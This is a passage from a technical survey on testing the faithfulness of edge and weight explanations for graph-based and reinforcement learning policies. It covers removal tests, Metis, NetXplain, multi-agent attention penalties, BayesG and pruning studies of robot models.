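Removal tests can miss edges that can substitute for each other. Suppose the chain through h2 in the example policy is replaced by two edges, a and b, that each deliver 1.5 to a unit whose output is capped at 1.5. At (1, 1), z is still 2.5. Deleting either edge alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers z to 1.0 and the probability by 0.193.

Both a and b therefore have a Fid+ of 0, while x1–h1 has 0.107. Someone pruning the policy might delete both a and b because each looks useless, which would do more damage than deleting x1–h1. Only a test that removes a and b together shows that the pair is important.

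Robust fidelity makes this problem worse. With α₁ = 0.1, it removes a and b together in only 1% of draws, so its Fid+ is 0.002 for the pair, compared with 0.011 for x1–h1. The pair ranks first under the original measure and last under the robust one. Mild removals keep the graph familiar, but they also usually leave a backup in place. Testing pairs of edges would detect these backups, but a network with 4,096 weights has more than eight million pairs, and the tests would still miss larger groups of backups.

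### A ground truth the model may not use

Comparing an explanation with a known correct answer doesn't require removing anything, but that answer usually describes the task rather than the model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by Faber and colleagues that a GNN may not use the pattern researchers planted in the data. Suppose the designer of the example policy knows that the right action depends only on x1, but x2 happened to agree with x1 during training. The policy learned to rely on both, and at (1, 1) it relies more on x2. An explainer that marks x1–h1 as most important would match the designer's answer but be wrong about the policy.

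Wang and colleagues found signs of this error when they explained saved versions of a GNN from different stages of training. GNNExplainer with soft masks and PGExplainer seemed to find the relevant edges even when the GNN performed badly. Comparing their explanations with the planted pattern would score both explainers as correct, although a model that can't do the task is unlikely to be using the pattern properly.

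The same doubt applies to the evidence for robust fidelity, because Zheng and colleagues judged it by its agreement with planted patterns. Their results are convincing only for models that use those patterns. A safer check is to build the dependence into the model by hand, as in the example policy, where the effect of every edge follows from the weights. Such networks are small and artificial, but a wrong ranking of their edges can be attributed to the explainer.

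## Policies that take a graph as input

Graph explainers score the edges of a model's input, so they apply directly to policies that take a graph as input. Researchers have tried them on systems for robots, computer networks and teams of agents, but some of these systems were not trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the studies compare a model's outputs with and without certain edges but do not check how well the system then performs its task.

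### Stacking blocks

In *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Wang and colleagues describe the block-moving policy mentioned in the first section. Its input graph has a node for each object and each goal position, with an edge between every pair. Each node has a type, three coordinates and a flag that shows whether a goal is filled or an object is already in a goal. The GNN chooses an object and a goal, and a ready-made routine moves the object there.

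This policy learned by imitation, without rewards. A simple hand-written program supplied 20 demonstrations, and training adjusted the GNN until its choices matched the program's.

GNNExplainer normally explains a prediction about a single node or a whole graph, but this policy chooses among all the nodes. Lin and colleagues therefore keep every node and mask only edges and features. They also cap the number of edges and features in an explanation, which makes explanations easier to compare than a size penalty would.

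The important edges always touched the selected object, a result described as plausible in the first section. The architecture makes this likely whatever the policy has learned. The GNN computes each object's score from that object's own node, so information about other blocks can only reach the node through an edge that touches it. The result isn't guaranteed, because the policy compares all the scores, and edges that affect other objects' scores can matter too. Running the explainer on an untrained GNN would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

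The feature scores are more informative, and some of them concern reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also trained the same kind of GNN with rewards, starting with two blocks and adding one at a time. This reward-trained policy had a success score of 0.67 with three blocks, while the imitation policies scored between 0.85 and 1.0 with nine. According to GNNExplainer's scores over 100 decisions in a five-block task, the reward-trained policy relied almost entirely on height, while the imitation policy also used the flag for unfilled goals.

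This may explain why the reward-trained policy did badly, since a policy that ignores the flag can't easily tell which goals are free. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't hide the flag from the better policy to see whether its performance fell.

Lin and colleagues also used GNNExplainer to investigate why a gated GNN generalized poorly. It scored 0.60 at building three stacks of three blocks, compared with 0.88 to 1.00 for the other three architectures. GNNExplainer ranked two coordinates as the gated GNN's most important features, while the other architectures learned to use the flag, one of them only with more data. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor generalization to overfitting. However, the gated GNN relied on the same two coordinates after 15,000 demonstrations as after five, so a shortage of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation.

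### Metis and the routing of traffic

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Metis, which uses a hypergraph. The edges of a hypergraph, called hyperedges, can each join any number of nodes. A computer network sends data along paths that each consist of several links. In the hypergraph for routing, each link is a node and each path is a hyperedge that joins the links it uses. An ordinary edge can't represent a whole path because it joins only two nodes.

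Metis scores the connections between paths and links. Suppose one path uses links 2, 5 and 6, and another uses links 1, 3, 6 and 8. This gives seven connections, and link 6 gets a separate score for each path. An operator can therefore see that a link is critical for one flow of traffic but not for another.

Let I be a table that contains 1 wherever path e uses link v and 0 elsewhere, and let W be the mask. Metis solves

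minimize D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁ Σ W_ev + λ₂ Σ H(W_ev), with 0 ≤ W_ev ≤ I_ev.

Y_I is the system's original output and Y_W is its output with the mask. D measures the change in output, using KL divergence for discrete outputs and squared difference for continuous ones. The other two terms penalize the mask's size and entropy, as in GNNExplainer. The constraint prevents the mask from adding links to a path.

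Unlike GNNExplainer, Metis compares whole outputs. Its KL divergence puts the masked output first, while the one used earlier for the example policy puts it second. With Metis's order, removing x1–h1 at x = (1, 1) would increase the divergence by 0.060 nats instead of 0.047, so the explanation would keep the edge at a slightly higher size penalty.

In Metis, Meng and colleagues apply the mask only to RouteNet*, a routing system that combines a GNN's delay predictions with routing decisions. They don't describe RouteNet* as reinforcement learning. They also study two reinforcement learning systems, Pensieve, which chooses the bitrate of streamed video, and AuTO, which schedules flows in data centers, but they explain these by training decision trees to copy the policies. They sketch hypergraphs for job scheduling and mobile networks without running the mask on them.

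Pensieve's decision tree split first on the bitrate of the previous piece of video, so Meng and colleagues rebuilt the neural network to feed this input directly into its output layer. After retraining, the new network gave viewers 5.1% better quality on average in the test set. The gain supports the idea that the input is useful for the task, although results from a retrained network can't show how the original one used it.

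For RouteNet*, the five highest mask values ranged only from 0.874 to 0.886, so their order means little. Meng and colleagues explained each one using the map of the network. Some marked the point where the chosen path diverged from longer ones, and others marked a choice that avoided a congested link. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the scores.

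Meng and colleagues also added up the mask values on each link and found a correlation of 0.81 between these sums and the links' traffic. This is weak support, because a link that lies on more paths tends to carry more traffic and has more mask values to add. A mask that gave every connection the same score would probably also produce a positive correlation. Averaging the values on each link would remove this effect.

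Their rerouting test is better evidence. Suppose an operator has to move a flow off its current path, and the two alternatives leave that path at different points. If the connection at one of these points has a low mask value, the original choice there mattered little, so the alternative that leaves there should be nearly as good. Meng and colleagues therefore predicted that the alternative leaving at the connection with the lower mask value would have less delay.

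Of 750 comparisons, 72% agreed with this prediction, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another 19% had the wrong sign but were close to agreeing. The comparisons share paths and traffic data, so they provide less evidence than 750 independent comparisons would. Still, the loss never used the delays of the alternative paths, so the mask predicted something it hadn't been fitted to.

### A GNN that produces the masks

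Metis needs 80 seconds on average to compute a mask for RouteNet*, which is too slow for decisions in a live network. *NetXplain* (Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2021) replaces the repeated optimization with a second GNN. This GNN takes the same kind of graph as the model it explains, but its final layer produces a mask. It learns from an iterative explainer's masks to produce similar ones in a single pass.

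PGExplainer also trains a network once and reuses it to explain new graphs, but its training checks each mask by running the predictor. NetXplain only learns to copy masks, so its masks can be no more faithful to the predictor than the ones it copies. If the iterative explainer gives different masks on repeated runs, as GNNExplainer often did in tests by Di Mauro and colleagues, a GNN trained on those masks would tend to learn a blend of them.

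Pujol-Perich and colleagues tested NetXplain on RouteNet. NetXplain produced explanations in milliseconds, and they were similar to those from the slower iterative method. It also handled new networks about as well as RouteNet does. These results show that NetXplain can substitute for the iterative method, but they are not an independent test of whether either explainer is faithful.

RouteNet predicts network performance and doesn't choose actions, so it isn't a policy. Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025) point out in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* that NetXplain explains only traffic delays. NetXplain's design could also be used to explain a policy that acts many times a second, provided someone first computed enough masks to train the explainer.

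### Explaining teams of agents

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar trained their policies by reinforcement. Their study, *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, asks which communication channels influence what each agent does. They used three simulated tasks:

- In Blind Navigation, each agent must reach its own goal without hitting the others, although it can't sense them.
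- In Passage, a team must move through a narrow gap in a wall and return to formation on the other side.
- In Discovery, at least two agents must meet at a hidden landmark.

The policies were trained for nine combinations of task and team size, with three, four or five agents per team. Every agent can receive messages from all agents, including itself. The GNN has one attention layer, which multiplies each incoming message by an attention weight. The weights on an agent's incoming messages add up to 1.

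Kailas and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, GraphMask and AttentionExplainer, which reports the attention weights as its explanation. They scored each explanation by fidelity and unfaithfulness at every step and averaged the scores over time. Unlike the signed measures in the previous section, their fidelity measures use the absolute change in output, so positive and negative changes can't cancel. They ran 50 episodes for each setting and compared the results with Mann–Whitney tests, which compare two samples by rank. They used a Bonferroni correction, which made each test stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

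On the unmodified policies, GNNExplainer had the best fidelity difference, followed by the attention weights. GraphMask had the worst fidelity difference and tended to have the worst unfaithfulness. The attention weights had slightly lower unfaithfulness than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations and slightly higher unfaithfulness in the other four.

Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's results to its hard masks, which can't represent a partial influence. That is likely, but the fidelity scores are also hard to compare because the explanations differ in size. Attention weights add up to 1 for each agent, while the other two explainers have no such restriction.

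The study also doesn't compare the explainers with random scores. Agarwal and colleagues found random edges hard to beat on other graphs, so ranking three explainers doesn't show whether the best one is good. With three to five agents, removing each channel in turn would be practical, and the results could serve as a reference.

### Training for better explanations

Kailas and colleagues then changed the training so that the policies would be easier to explain. They added a penalty on attention entropy to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

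L = L_RL + λ H(α), with H(α) = −Σ α log α.

The entropy is highest when an agent spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to a single sender. The penalty therefore encourages each agent to attend to fewer teammates. The penalty's weight λ was 10 for Blind Navigation and 50 for the other two tasks.

With this penalty, the attention weights became the best explanation on both fidelity difference and unfaithfulness. GraphMask's unfaithfulness also fell, but its fidelity difference barely changed because sufficiency improved while necessity worsened. The results for GNNExplainer were mixed.

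The advantage of attention weights shrank when policies trained for one team size controlled larger teams in Blind Navigation. The best method alternated between GNNExplainer and attention weights as the number of extra agents grew. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the penalty influences attention less at team sizes not used in training.

The penalty had little effect on Blind Navigation, except that the success rate for five agents rose from 0.80 to 0.90. In Discovery, the average number of steps rose from 112 to 145 for teams of three and from 95 to 135 for teams of four, although the variation between episodes was very large. The results for Passage were mixed. In the table, success is the share of agents that reached their goals.

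| Team size | Entropy penalty | Reward | Success | Episodes without agents colliding | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 54.5 | 1.00 | 30% | 45 |
| 3 | yes | 55.6 | 1.00 | 69% | 49 |
| 4 | no | 44.5 | 0.69 | 58% | 120 |
| 4 | yes | 32.1 | 1.00 | 32% | 120 |
| 5 | no | 37.9 | 0.91 | 11% | 85 |
| 5 | yes | 33.2 | 0.99 | 22% | 100 |

Kailas and colleagues conclude that the penalty generally reduces performance little, if at all. The four-agent result in Passage doesn't fit this conclusion well. All the agents now reached their goals, but the reward fell by 28% and the agents collided with each other more often. The fall in reward is about 2.7 standard errors with 50 episodes per policy, so variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs still could, and testing that would require repeated training. An agent also hit an obstacle in almost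 every Passage episode, with or without the penalty.

The penalty improves explanations partly by producing a different policy, in which the team has learned to concentrate its attention. That is fine if the new policy is the one deployed, but its explanations may be of little use for understanding how the original team coordinated.

### Testing the argument for the penalty

Kailas and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the penalty. They treat the attention weights as one graph and 1 minus each weight as its complement. The distance between the two graphs is

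D(α) = Σ |α − (1 − α)| = Σ |2α − 1|,

summed over all channels. They show that this distance is smallest when attention is uniform, which is also where entropy is highest. Both D and the negative of entropy are convex. From this they conclude that lowering the entropy increases the distance, which should make the explanation more necessary and more sufficient.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because two convex functions can have the same minimum and still disagree elsewhere. If none of an agent's weights is above one half, every term |2α − 1| equals 1 − 2α, and for N agents these terms add up to N − 2 however the weights are divided. The distance starts to grow only when one weight, a, passes one half, and the sum is then N − 2 + 4(a − ½).

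The table shows five ways for an agent in a team of three to divide its attention. The last column is explained below.

| Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Distance | Fidelity difference for equal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.0 | −0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.4 | −0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

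Changing the weights from uniform to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lowers the entropy but leaves the distance at 1.0. Changing them from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) lowers both. An agent that needs information from exactly two senders could therefore keep the penalty fairly low without increasing the distance.

Kailas and colleagues note that the distance is flat near uniform attention, and give this as a reason to penalize entropy instead. But the flat region extends well beyond that. In a team of five, one weight has to rise from 0.2 to above 0.5 before the distance changes. The argument works for agents that attend almost entirely to one sender, and a strong penalty may produce such agents.

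The distance also doesn't measure what the policy does with the messages. It reaches its maximum if every agent attends only to itself, which would suggest that the agents aren't communicating. The tasks make this less likely, because agents that can't sense one another need information from their teammates, but the distance alone doesn't rule it out.

A simpler mechanism could explain the better scores. Suppose an agent's output is the sum of its incoming messages, each multiplied by its attention weight, and every message equals 1. The attention weights sum to 1, so the full output is 1. If the evaluation uses the attention weights as the mask and multiplies each weighted message by it, the explanation gives Σ α² and its complement gives 1 − Σ α². The fidelity difference is therefore 2 Σ α² − 1, shown in the last column of the table.

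In every row, the attention weights exactly match each sender's contribution, so they are equally accurate as explanations. Yet their score rises from −0.33 to 1.00 as attention becomes more concentrated. Uniform attention scores badly because its mask cuts every message to a third, whereas the complement keeps two thirds. The size of this effect in the real experiments depends on how the evaluation applied the masks and how the messages differed. Comparing masks that keep the same number of channels would help separate this effect from a real improvement in faithfulness.

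The measures also compare actions one step at a time, so they don't show which channels the team needs to succeed. If a single message prevents a collision in an episode of 50 steps, averaging over time divides its score by 50. A channel that slightly changes every action may score higher, even if the team would reach its goals without it. Blocking a channel for whole episodes and recording the reward, success rate and collisions would test whether the team needs it.

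### Learning the mask with the policy

The entropy penalty makes a policy's attention more selective but still gives every message some weight. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2025) introduces BayesG, a method developed for traffic signals that learns to drop messages completely. Each agent controls one intersection and can communicate only with neighboring intersections. At each decision, the agent's policy samples a mask that keeps or removes each of the channels to its neighbors, and a GNN computes the policy's input from the channels that remain.

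The probability of keeping a channel depends on the neighbors' traffic, recent history and likely actions. BayesG uses the same kind of relaxed draw as PGExplainer. For each agent, training maximizes

E[−L_policy] − Σ KL(q ‖ λ),

where L_policy is the reinforcement learning loss with the mask in place, q is the probability of keeping a channel, and λ is a keeping probability that the researchers set in advance. The formula is an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a standard objective in Bayesian statistics for approximating an unknown distribution. The first term favors masks that help the agent earn reward, while the second penalizes keeping probabilities that differ from λ.

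The second term affects how to read the scores. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.37 nats whether a channel is kept with probability 0.9 or 0.1. If a channel makes no difference to the policy loss, the best value of q is λ itself, so an irrelevant channel can score 0.5, whereas GNNExplainer's size penalty would push its score toward zero. A score well below λ means that the channel does harm on average, at least as measured by the training signal.

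Duan and colleagues tested BayesG on five simulated road networks, from a grid of 25 intersections to a part of Manhattan with 167. Over five training runs on each network, BayesG earned more reward than six other multi-agent methods. To test whether the mask was responsible, they compared the learned mask with a random mask and with no mask on two networks, Monaco (28 intersections) and part of Manhattan (51). The learned mask gave the best results, and random masking severely reduced performance.

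The result without a mask shows that dropping some messages can help an agent learn. The result with random masks suggests that which messages are dropped matters, but this comparison is fair only if both masks drop similar numbers of channels. Neither result shows that the policy needs the remaining channels, because a GNN can receive a message and barely use it. Testing this would require removing the high-scoring channels from the trained policy and measuring the loss of reward.

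BayesG trains its GNN with some channels missing, so graphs with channels removed resemble those it was trained on. This avoids a weakness of explainers that work on a finished policy. F-Fidelity uses fine-tuning for the same purpose. When BayesG drops a message, the agent also makes its decision without that message, whereas a soft mask represents a change that never occurs when the policy is in use.

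Duan and colleagues also examined the mask at one moment in the grid simulation. They found strong links from intersections with little traffic toward congested areas, and interpret these as agents holding back traffic before it reaches a jam. This is plausible, since traffic engineers use similar strategies. A stronger test would be to vary the congestion and check whether the mask changes with it.

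### Comparing edge scores with known constraints

For most policies, nobody knows which edges should matter. Optimal control offers a partial reference because a solver can identify which constraints limit its solution. Lee and Mitrai (2026) used this reference in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, a study outside reinforcement learning. They trained a GNN to copy a solver's decisions for a chemical reactor, then explained the GNN's output with GNNExplainer.

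The controller sets the flow into the reactor at 20 points in time so that a concentration follows a target. The input graph has nodes for variables, such as the flow at one moment, and nodes for constraints. An edge joins each variable to each constraint it appears in. Mass-balance constraints describe how the concentration changes, and ramping constraints limit how fast the flow can rise or fall. An inequality constraint is active if the solution is exactly at its limit. Relaxing an inactive constraint slightly would not change the solution.

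Lee and Mitrai generated 10,000 problems and used 85% of them for training. In the test problem they chose to explain, the GNN's flow differed from the solver's by an average of 0.75 liters per minute, or 2.4%. The masked graph changed the GNN's output by an average of 0.34 liters per minute, less than half of that difference, so the explanation preserved the predictions fairly closely. GNNExplainer took about two seconds per decision.

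The table shows the top five edges for the first flow decision, u₀. The concentration at time t is xₜ.

| Edge | Score | Status of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ – mass balance at t = 1 | 1.000 | equality |
| x₁₉ – mass balance at t = 19 | 0.957 | equality |
| u₀ – limit on increase at t = 0 | 0.896 | inactive |
| u₀ – limit on decrease at t = 0 | 0.848 | active |
| x₁₇ – mass balance at t = 17 | 0.785 | equality |

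The top five only partly match the solver's list of active constraints. They include the active limit on decreasing the flow, but the inactive limit on increasing it ranks higher. None of the active limits on decreasing the flow at later steps are in the top five.

The inactive constraint's high score could still be faithful to the GNN but misleading about the control problem. A constraint node contains only the constraint's type and time, not whether it is active, so the GNN has to infer this from other features and may use an edge to an inactive constraint to do so.

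The edges near the end of the time horizon raise the same issue, because it seems odd that the first decision should depend so strongly on time steps 17 and 19. Lee and Mitrai point out that their GNN adds an average over all nodes to each prediction, which gives distant nodes a direct route to the output. They also suggest that GNNExplainer may have found only a locally optimal mask. Retraining without the average would help test the first explanation, and repeating the optimization from different starting points would test the second.

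Lee and Mitrai state that their method explains the GNN's prediction and not necessarily the solver, so each needs its own experiment. Removing the limit on increasing the flow and solving the problem again would show whether the solution depends on that limit. To test the GNN's prediction, one could delete the corresponding edge and run the GNN again.

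## Testing weight scores by running the policy

Fidelity measures compare a network's outputs on one state at a time, but a policy earns reward over whole episodes. Changing its weights changes the agent's actions, and so the states it has to act in later. Running the altered policy is the only reliable way to measure how much reward it loses.

### Recorded states and new episodes

A quicker test is to record states while the original policy runs, feed them to the altered policy and count how often the two policies choose the same action. This action agreement can be a poor predictor of the altered policy's return in new episodes.

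Small errors can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the example policy has to go right ten times in a row at x = (1, 1). Its chance of success is 0.924¹⁰, or 45%. Deleting x1–h1 lowers the probability of going right by only 0.107 per step, but the chance of success falls to 13%. Large changes can be harmless, for instance if the agent can correct a wrong turn on its next step.

Recordings can also miss edges that become important only after a deletion. Suppose going right keeps the agent at (1, −1), where h2 is off and x2–h2 scores zero. Deleting x1–h1 makes the agent go left half the time. If going left leads to (1, 1), the agent reaches a state where its action depends on the chain through h2, which looked useless in the recording.

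In *AutoPruner*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the chosen actions changed on a set of recorded inputs. They used these measurements to choose eight layers to delete, then ran the policy in simulation without retraining it. One model succeeded in 72% of episodes on a suite of long tasks, compared with 44% when they chose layers by how closely the layers' representations resembled those of neighbouring layers, and 0% when they chose layers at random.

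The recorded actions therefore helped to choose layers, although each comparison used only one random choice. But they didn't show that success would fall from the intact model's 95% to 72%.

Lin and colleagues also found that deleting two layers together nearly always changed the actions less than the sum of the changes from deleting each layer alone. They measured only the size of each change, not its direction, and changes in different directions partly cancel even if each layer acts independently, so this result isn't strong evidence that the layers interact.

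### A removal test, step by step

A test of weight scores by return could run as follows:

1. Train several policies from different random seeds, freeze them and score their weights.
2. Delete the top-ranked 1% of each policy's weights, then 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Separately, keep only these fractions and delete the rest.
3. Run each altered policy for hundreds of new episodes, with the same starting states for all of them.
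4. Plot the average return against the fraction deleted or kept. With a good ranking, return should fall quickly in the deletion test and approach its original level quickly in the keeping test.
5. Repeat the test with random sets of weights, and with rankings by size and by weight times gradient.

The whole curve matters because the best ranking can depend on how much the tester removes. In the long tasks above, the policy could lose one more layer under the similarity ranking than under the action-based one before success fell below 90%, but the similarity ranking did much worse at eight layers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a similar approach for language models, which scores methods by the area under a faithfulness curve across circuit sizes.

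Detecting differences in return also requires many episodes. With 200 episodes per policy, success rates of 90% and 85% are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, compared with 2.4 with 500 episodes. More episodes can't replace more seeds, because they only measure the same trained policy more precisely.

Comparing the top-ranked weights with random sets of the same size tests whether the ranking does better than chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), another study of language models, compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. But a ranking can pass this test just by favouring large weights or an important layer. A stricter control replaces each selected weight with a random one of similar magnitude from the same layer.

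In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) trained agents, deleted the smallest 20% of the weights across the whole network, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again, repeating this many times. They then shuffled the deleted positions within each layer. In agents that learned by copying an expert, the shuffled version did worse than the original but better than deleting weights at random across the whole network, so part of the original's advantage came only from how many weights each layer lost. In some reinforcement learning tasks, however, shuffling within layers did worse than fully random deletion.

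Gradient rankings are an important comparison because they take little compute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, includes a gradient approximation to the effect of changing each edge and a slower search that tries removing edges one at a time. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings on simulated robots. Deleting the smallest weights gave the most stable returns. A gradient score was competitive on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but failed in more complex environments. Pedley and colleagues suggest that a gradient at one moment is a poor guide to a weight's long-term contribution. They pruned during training, though, so the result may not hold for finished policies.

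### Zeroing, averaging or retraining

Setting a weight to zero removes both the average input the edge gives the receiving unit and any variation in that input. In the earlier case where x1 is always 1, zeroing x1–h1 changes the output even though the edge carries no information. Mean replacement deletes the weight and adds its average contribution to the receiving unit's bias. In this case it adds 2.0 × 1 = 2.0, so the output stays the same.

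Zeroing tests whether a weight can be removed without any other adjustment, while mean replacement tests whether the policy uses the information the weight carries. However, the average may be unrealistic. If x1 is 0 in half the states and 2 in the other half, its average of 1 never occurs. Resample ablation, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses, avoids this by inserting a value from another case. In a policy, new random values at every step make the agent's behaviour noisier, so this test needs more episodes.

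Retraining after deletion can hide what the original policy relied on, as it can in Taghian Jazi's tests. Lin and colleagues deleted two different sets of eight layers from the same robot model. Without retraining, one version succeeded in 85.8% of episodes and the other in 13.8%. After the same 10,000 steps of retraining, they reached 91.6% and 92.8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues point out that the order reversed, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that retraining erased the 72-point gap.

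A network can perform well even after random weights are deleted, if it is trained afterwards. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted random weights once before training and found that the networks scaled better than full ones. A test of an explanation of a finished policy should therefore keep all weights outside the intervention fixed.

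### Undoing an update

Some methods, including REVEAL-IT, score the change that training makes to a weight instead of the weight itself. The right test of such an update score is to restore the weight's value from before the update and leave the other weights alone, rather than to delete the weight.

Suppose an update to the example policy raised x1–h1 from 1.0 to 2.0 and x2–h2 from 0.4 to 0.5. The table shows how much the probability of going right falls at (1, 1).

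| Edge | Fall when the update is undone | Fall when the edge is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| x1–h1 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| x2–h2 | 0.024 | 0.193 |

The update to x1–h1 mattered more, although x2–h2 is the more important edge. A correct update score would therefore fail a deletion test here.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) introduced a version of this test for whole layers. The test resets one layer of a trained network to its initial weights or to a saved earlier version, then measures performance without retraining. The paper calls a layer "ambient" if the reset makes almost no difference and "critical" otherwise. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied the test to policies to study how the difficulty of the training task affects them. It also notes that later layers in image classifiers often changed a lot during training, yet resetting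 them did little harm, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its importance.

Neither study restores individual weights, but the same method would work for them. A tester could undo the top-ranked updates and measure how much the return falls, then do the same with random updates of similar size in the same layers. The reverse test would start from the earlier policy and apply only the top-ranked updates. Ao and colleagues don't report either test for REVEAL-IT.

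Undoing an update can also create a combination of weights that never existed during training. If two weights changed together and their effects cancelled, restoring only one may badly harm the policy's performance, even though the two updates together achieved nothing. Restoring groups of updates as well as single ones would reveal such cases. The effect of one small update may also be hard to detect amid the variation between episodes, so comparing policies further apart in training is more practical.

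### Scrambling the weights

A score that stays the same when a policy's weights are randomized can't describe what the policy learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones and comparing the explanations before and after. The test randomizes layers either cumulatively or individually.

Huber and colleagues ran the cumulative version on Atari agents, using 1,000 states from each of four games. The shapes in LIME's saliency maps stayed very similar as the researchers scrambled the network, possibly because LIME scores whole segments whose outlines come from the image. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues was less sensitive to changes in the output layer than a method that covers parts of the image.

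For weight scores, the test could shuffle the weights within each layer, recompute the scores and measure the rank correlation between the old and new scores in each layer. This would detect a graph explainer that scores edges by their position in the network and ignores the weights. If the explainer uses a separate GNN as its predictor, scrambling that GNN would be a second check, because the scores should also depend on what the GNN learned.

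Passing these checks is weak evidence that a method works. Ranking weights by size passes because the ranking changes completely when the weights change, but it can still be wrong about what the policy depends on. Huber and colleagues also say that these checks identify methods that don't work at all but don't measure how well the others perform.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity-check results depend on the task and data, and that two common gradient methods passed on tasks designed to control for this. An evaluator should therefore test a method in several environments before rejecting it.

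### Networks with a known mechanism

The strongest way to check edge scores is to compute them on a network whose mechanism the evaluator already knows. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers build such networks either by compiling a simple program directly into weights or by training a network under constraints that make it follow a chosen mechanism.

The same approach would work for a policy. A designer could write a rule for a small grid world, turn it into weights and add edges that would mislead a poor explainer. For instance, the example policy could include an extra unit h3 that reads x1 through a weight of 5.0 but has an outgoing weight of zero. Ranking edges by weight size would put x1–h3 first, although deleting it changes nothing in any state. Adding a pair of edges that can replace each other would test whether the explainer detects backups.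 However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee good results on an ordinary policy.

Current benchmarks of edge scores focus on language models. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding the nodes and edges behind a behaviour, and has a public leaderboard. In the shared task built on it, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. No benchmark appears to test edge scores on reinforcement learning policies with known mechanisms.

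### How many weights can a policy lose?

Pruning studies suggest that many policies have far more weights than they need, but how many can be removed depends on whether training continues. Pedley and colleagues removed weights gradually during training. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) also combined pruning with training. In *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), Jabbour, Kim and colleagues instead set half the weights of already trained vision-language-action models to zero.

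| Study | Policy | Removed | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedley and colleagues | HalfCheetah | up to about 70% of weights | yes | ordinary return maintained |
| Pedley and colleagues | Hopper | about 40% of weights | yes | return starts to suffer beyond this point |
| *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* | three control tasks | at least half the parameters | yes | at least 95% of baseline score |
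| Jabbour and colleagues | OpenVLA, a robot arm | 50% of weights | no | success falls from 85.2% to 0% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | NaVILA, a legged robot | 50% of weights | no | success falls from 43.0% to 0% |
| Lin and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, object tasks | 28 of 32 backbone layers | yes | success falls from 98.2% to 92.6% |

The last three rows also differ in model and pruning method, so retraining alone can't explain the contrast between them. But *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in OpenVLA-OFT. Removing 63% of the language backbone's parameters cut success on long tasks from 93.2% to 0.8%, and whether the pruned policy was usable depended on retraining.

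Deleting weights harms language models much less than robot models. Jabbour and colleagues cite a language model that lost only about 3% of its accuracy after half its weights were removed. They suggest that robot models spread useful information more evenly across their weights. The tests also differ, since a language benchmark scores separate answers, while a robot has to keep choosing well throughout an episode. On navigation, Jabbour and colleagues restored success to 44% without retraining by adding back a compressed approximation of the deleted weights. The policy may therefore have lost a pattern across many weights, which scores for single weights could miss.

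Earlier work had found considerable redundancy. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) found that image classifiers contain small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can learn roughly as well as the full network when trained alone. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) found that sparse networks outperform dense ones with the same number of parameters.

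Vischer and colleagues found winning tickets in reinforcement learning too, but these policies began to lose return at lower sparsity than policies trained to copy an expert. They suggest that an agent needs some weights for exploration but not afterwards. *RLx2* (2022) reports that tickets did worse in reinforcement learning than a method that keeps changing the connections during training, but worked well when the policy was trained to copy an expert.

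In Vischer and colleagues' experiments, the choice of which weights to keep usually mattered more than their initial values. Pruning also removed irrelevant inputs. In a navigation task, it deleted the pixels for places that a patrolling enemy could never reach. A full network given only the remaining inputs learned as quickly as before, which confirms that the task doesn't require the deleted ones.

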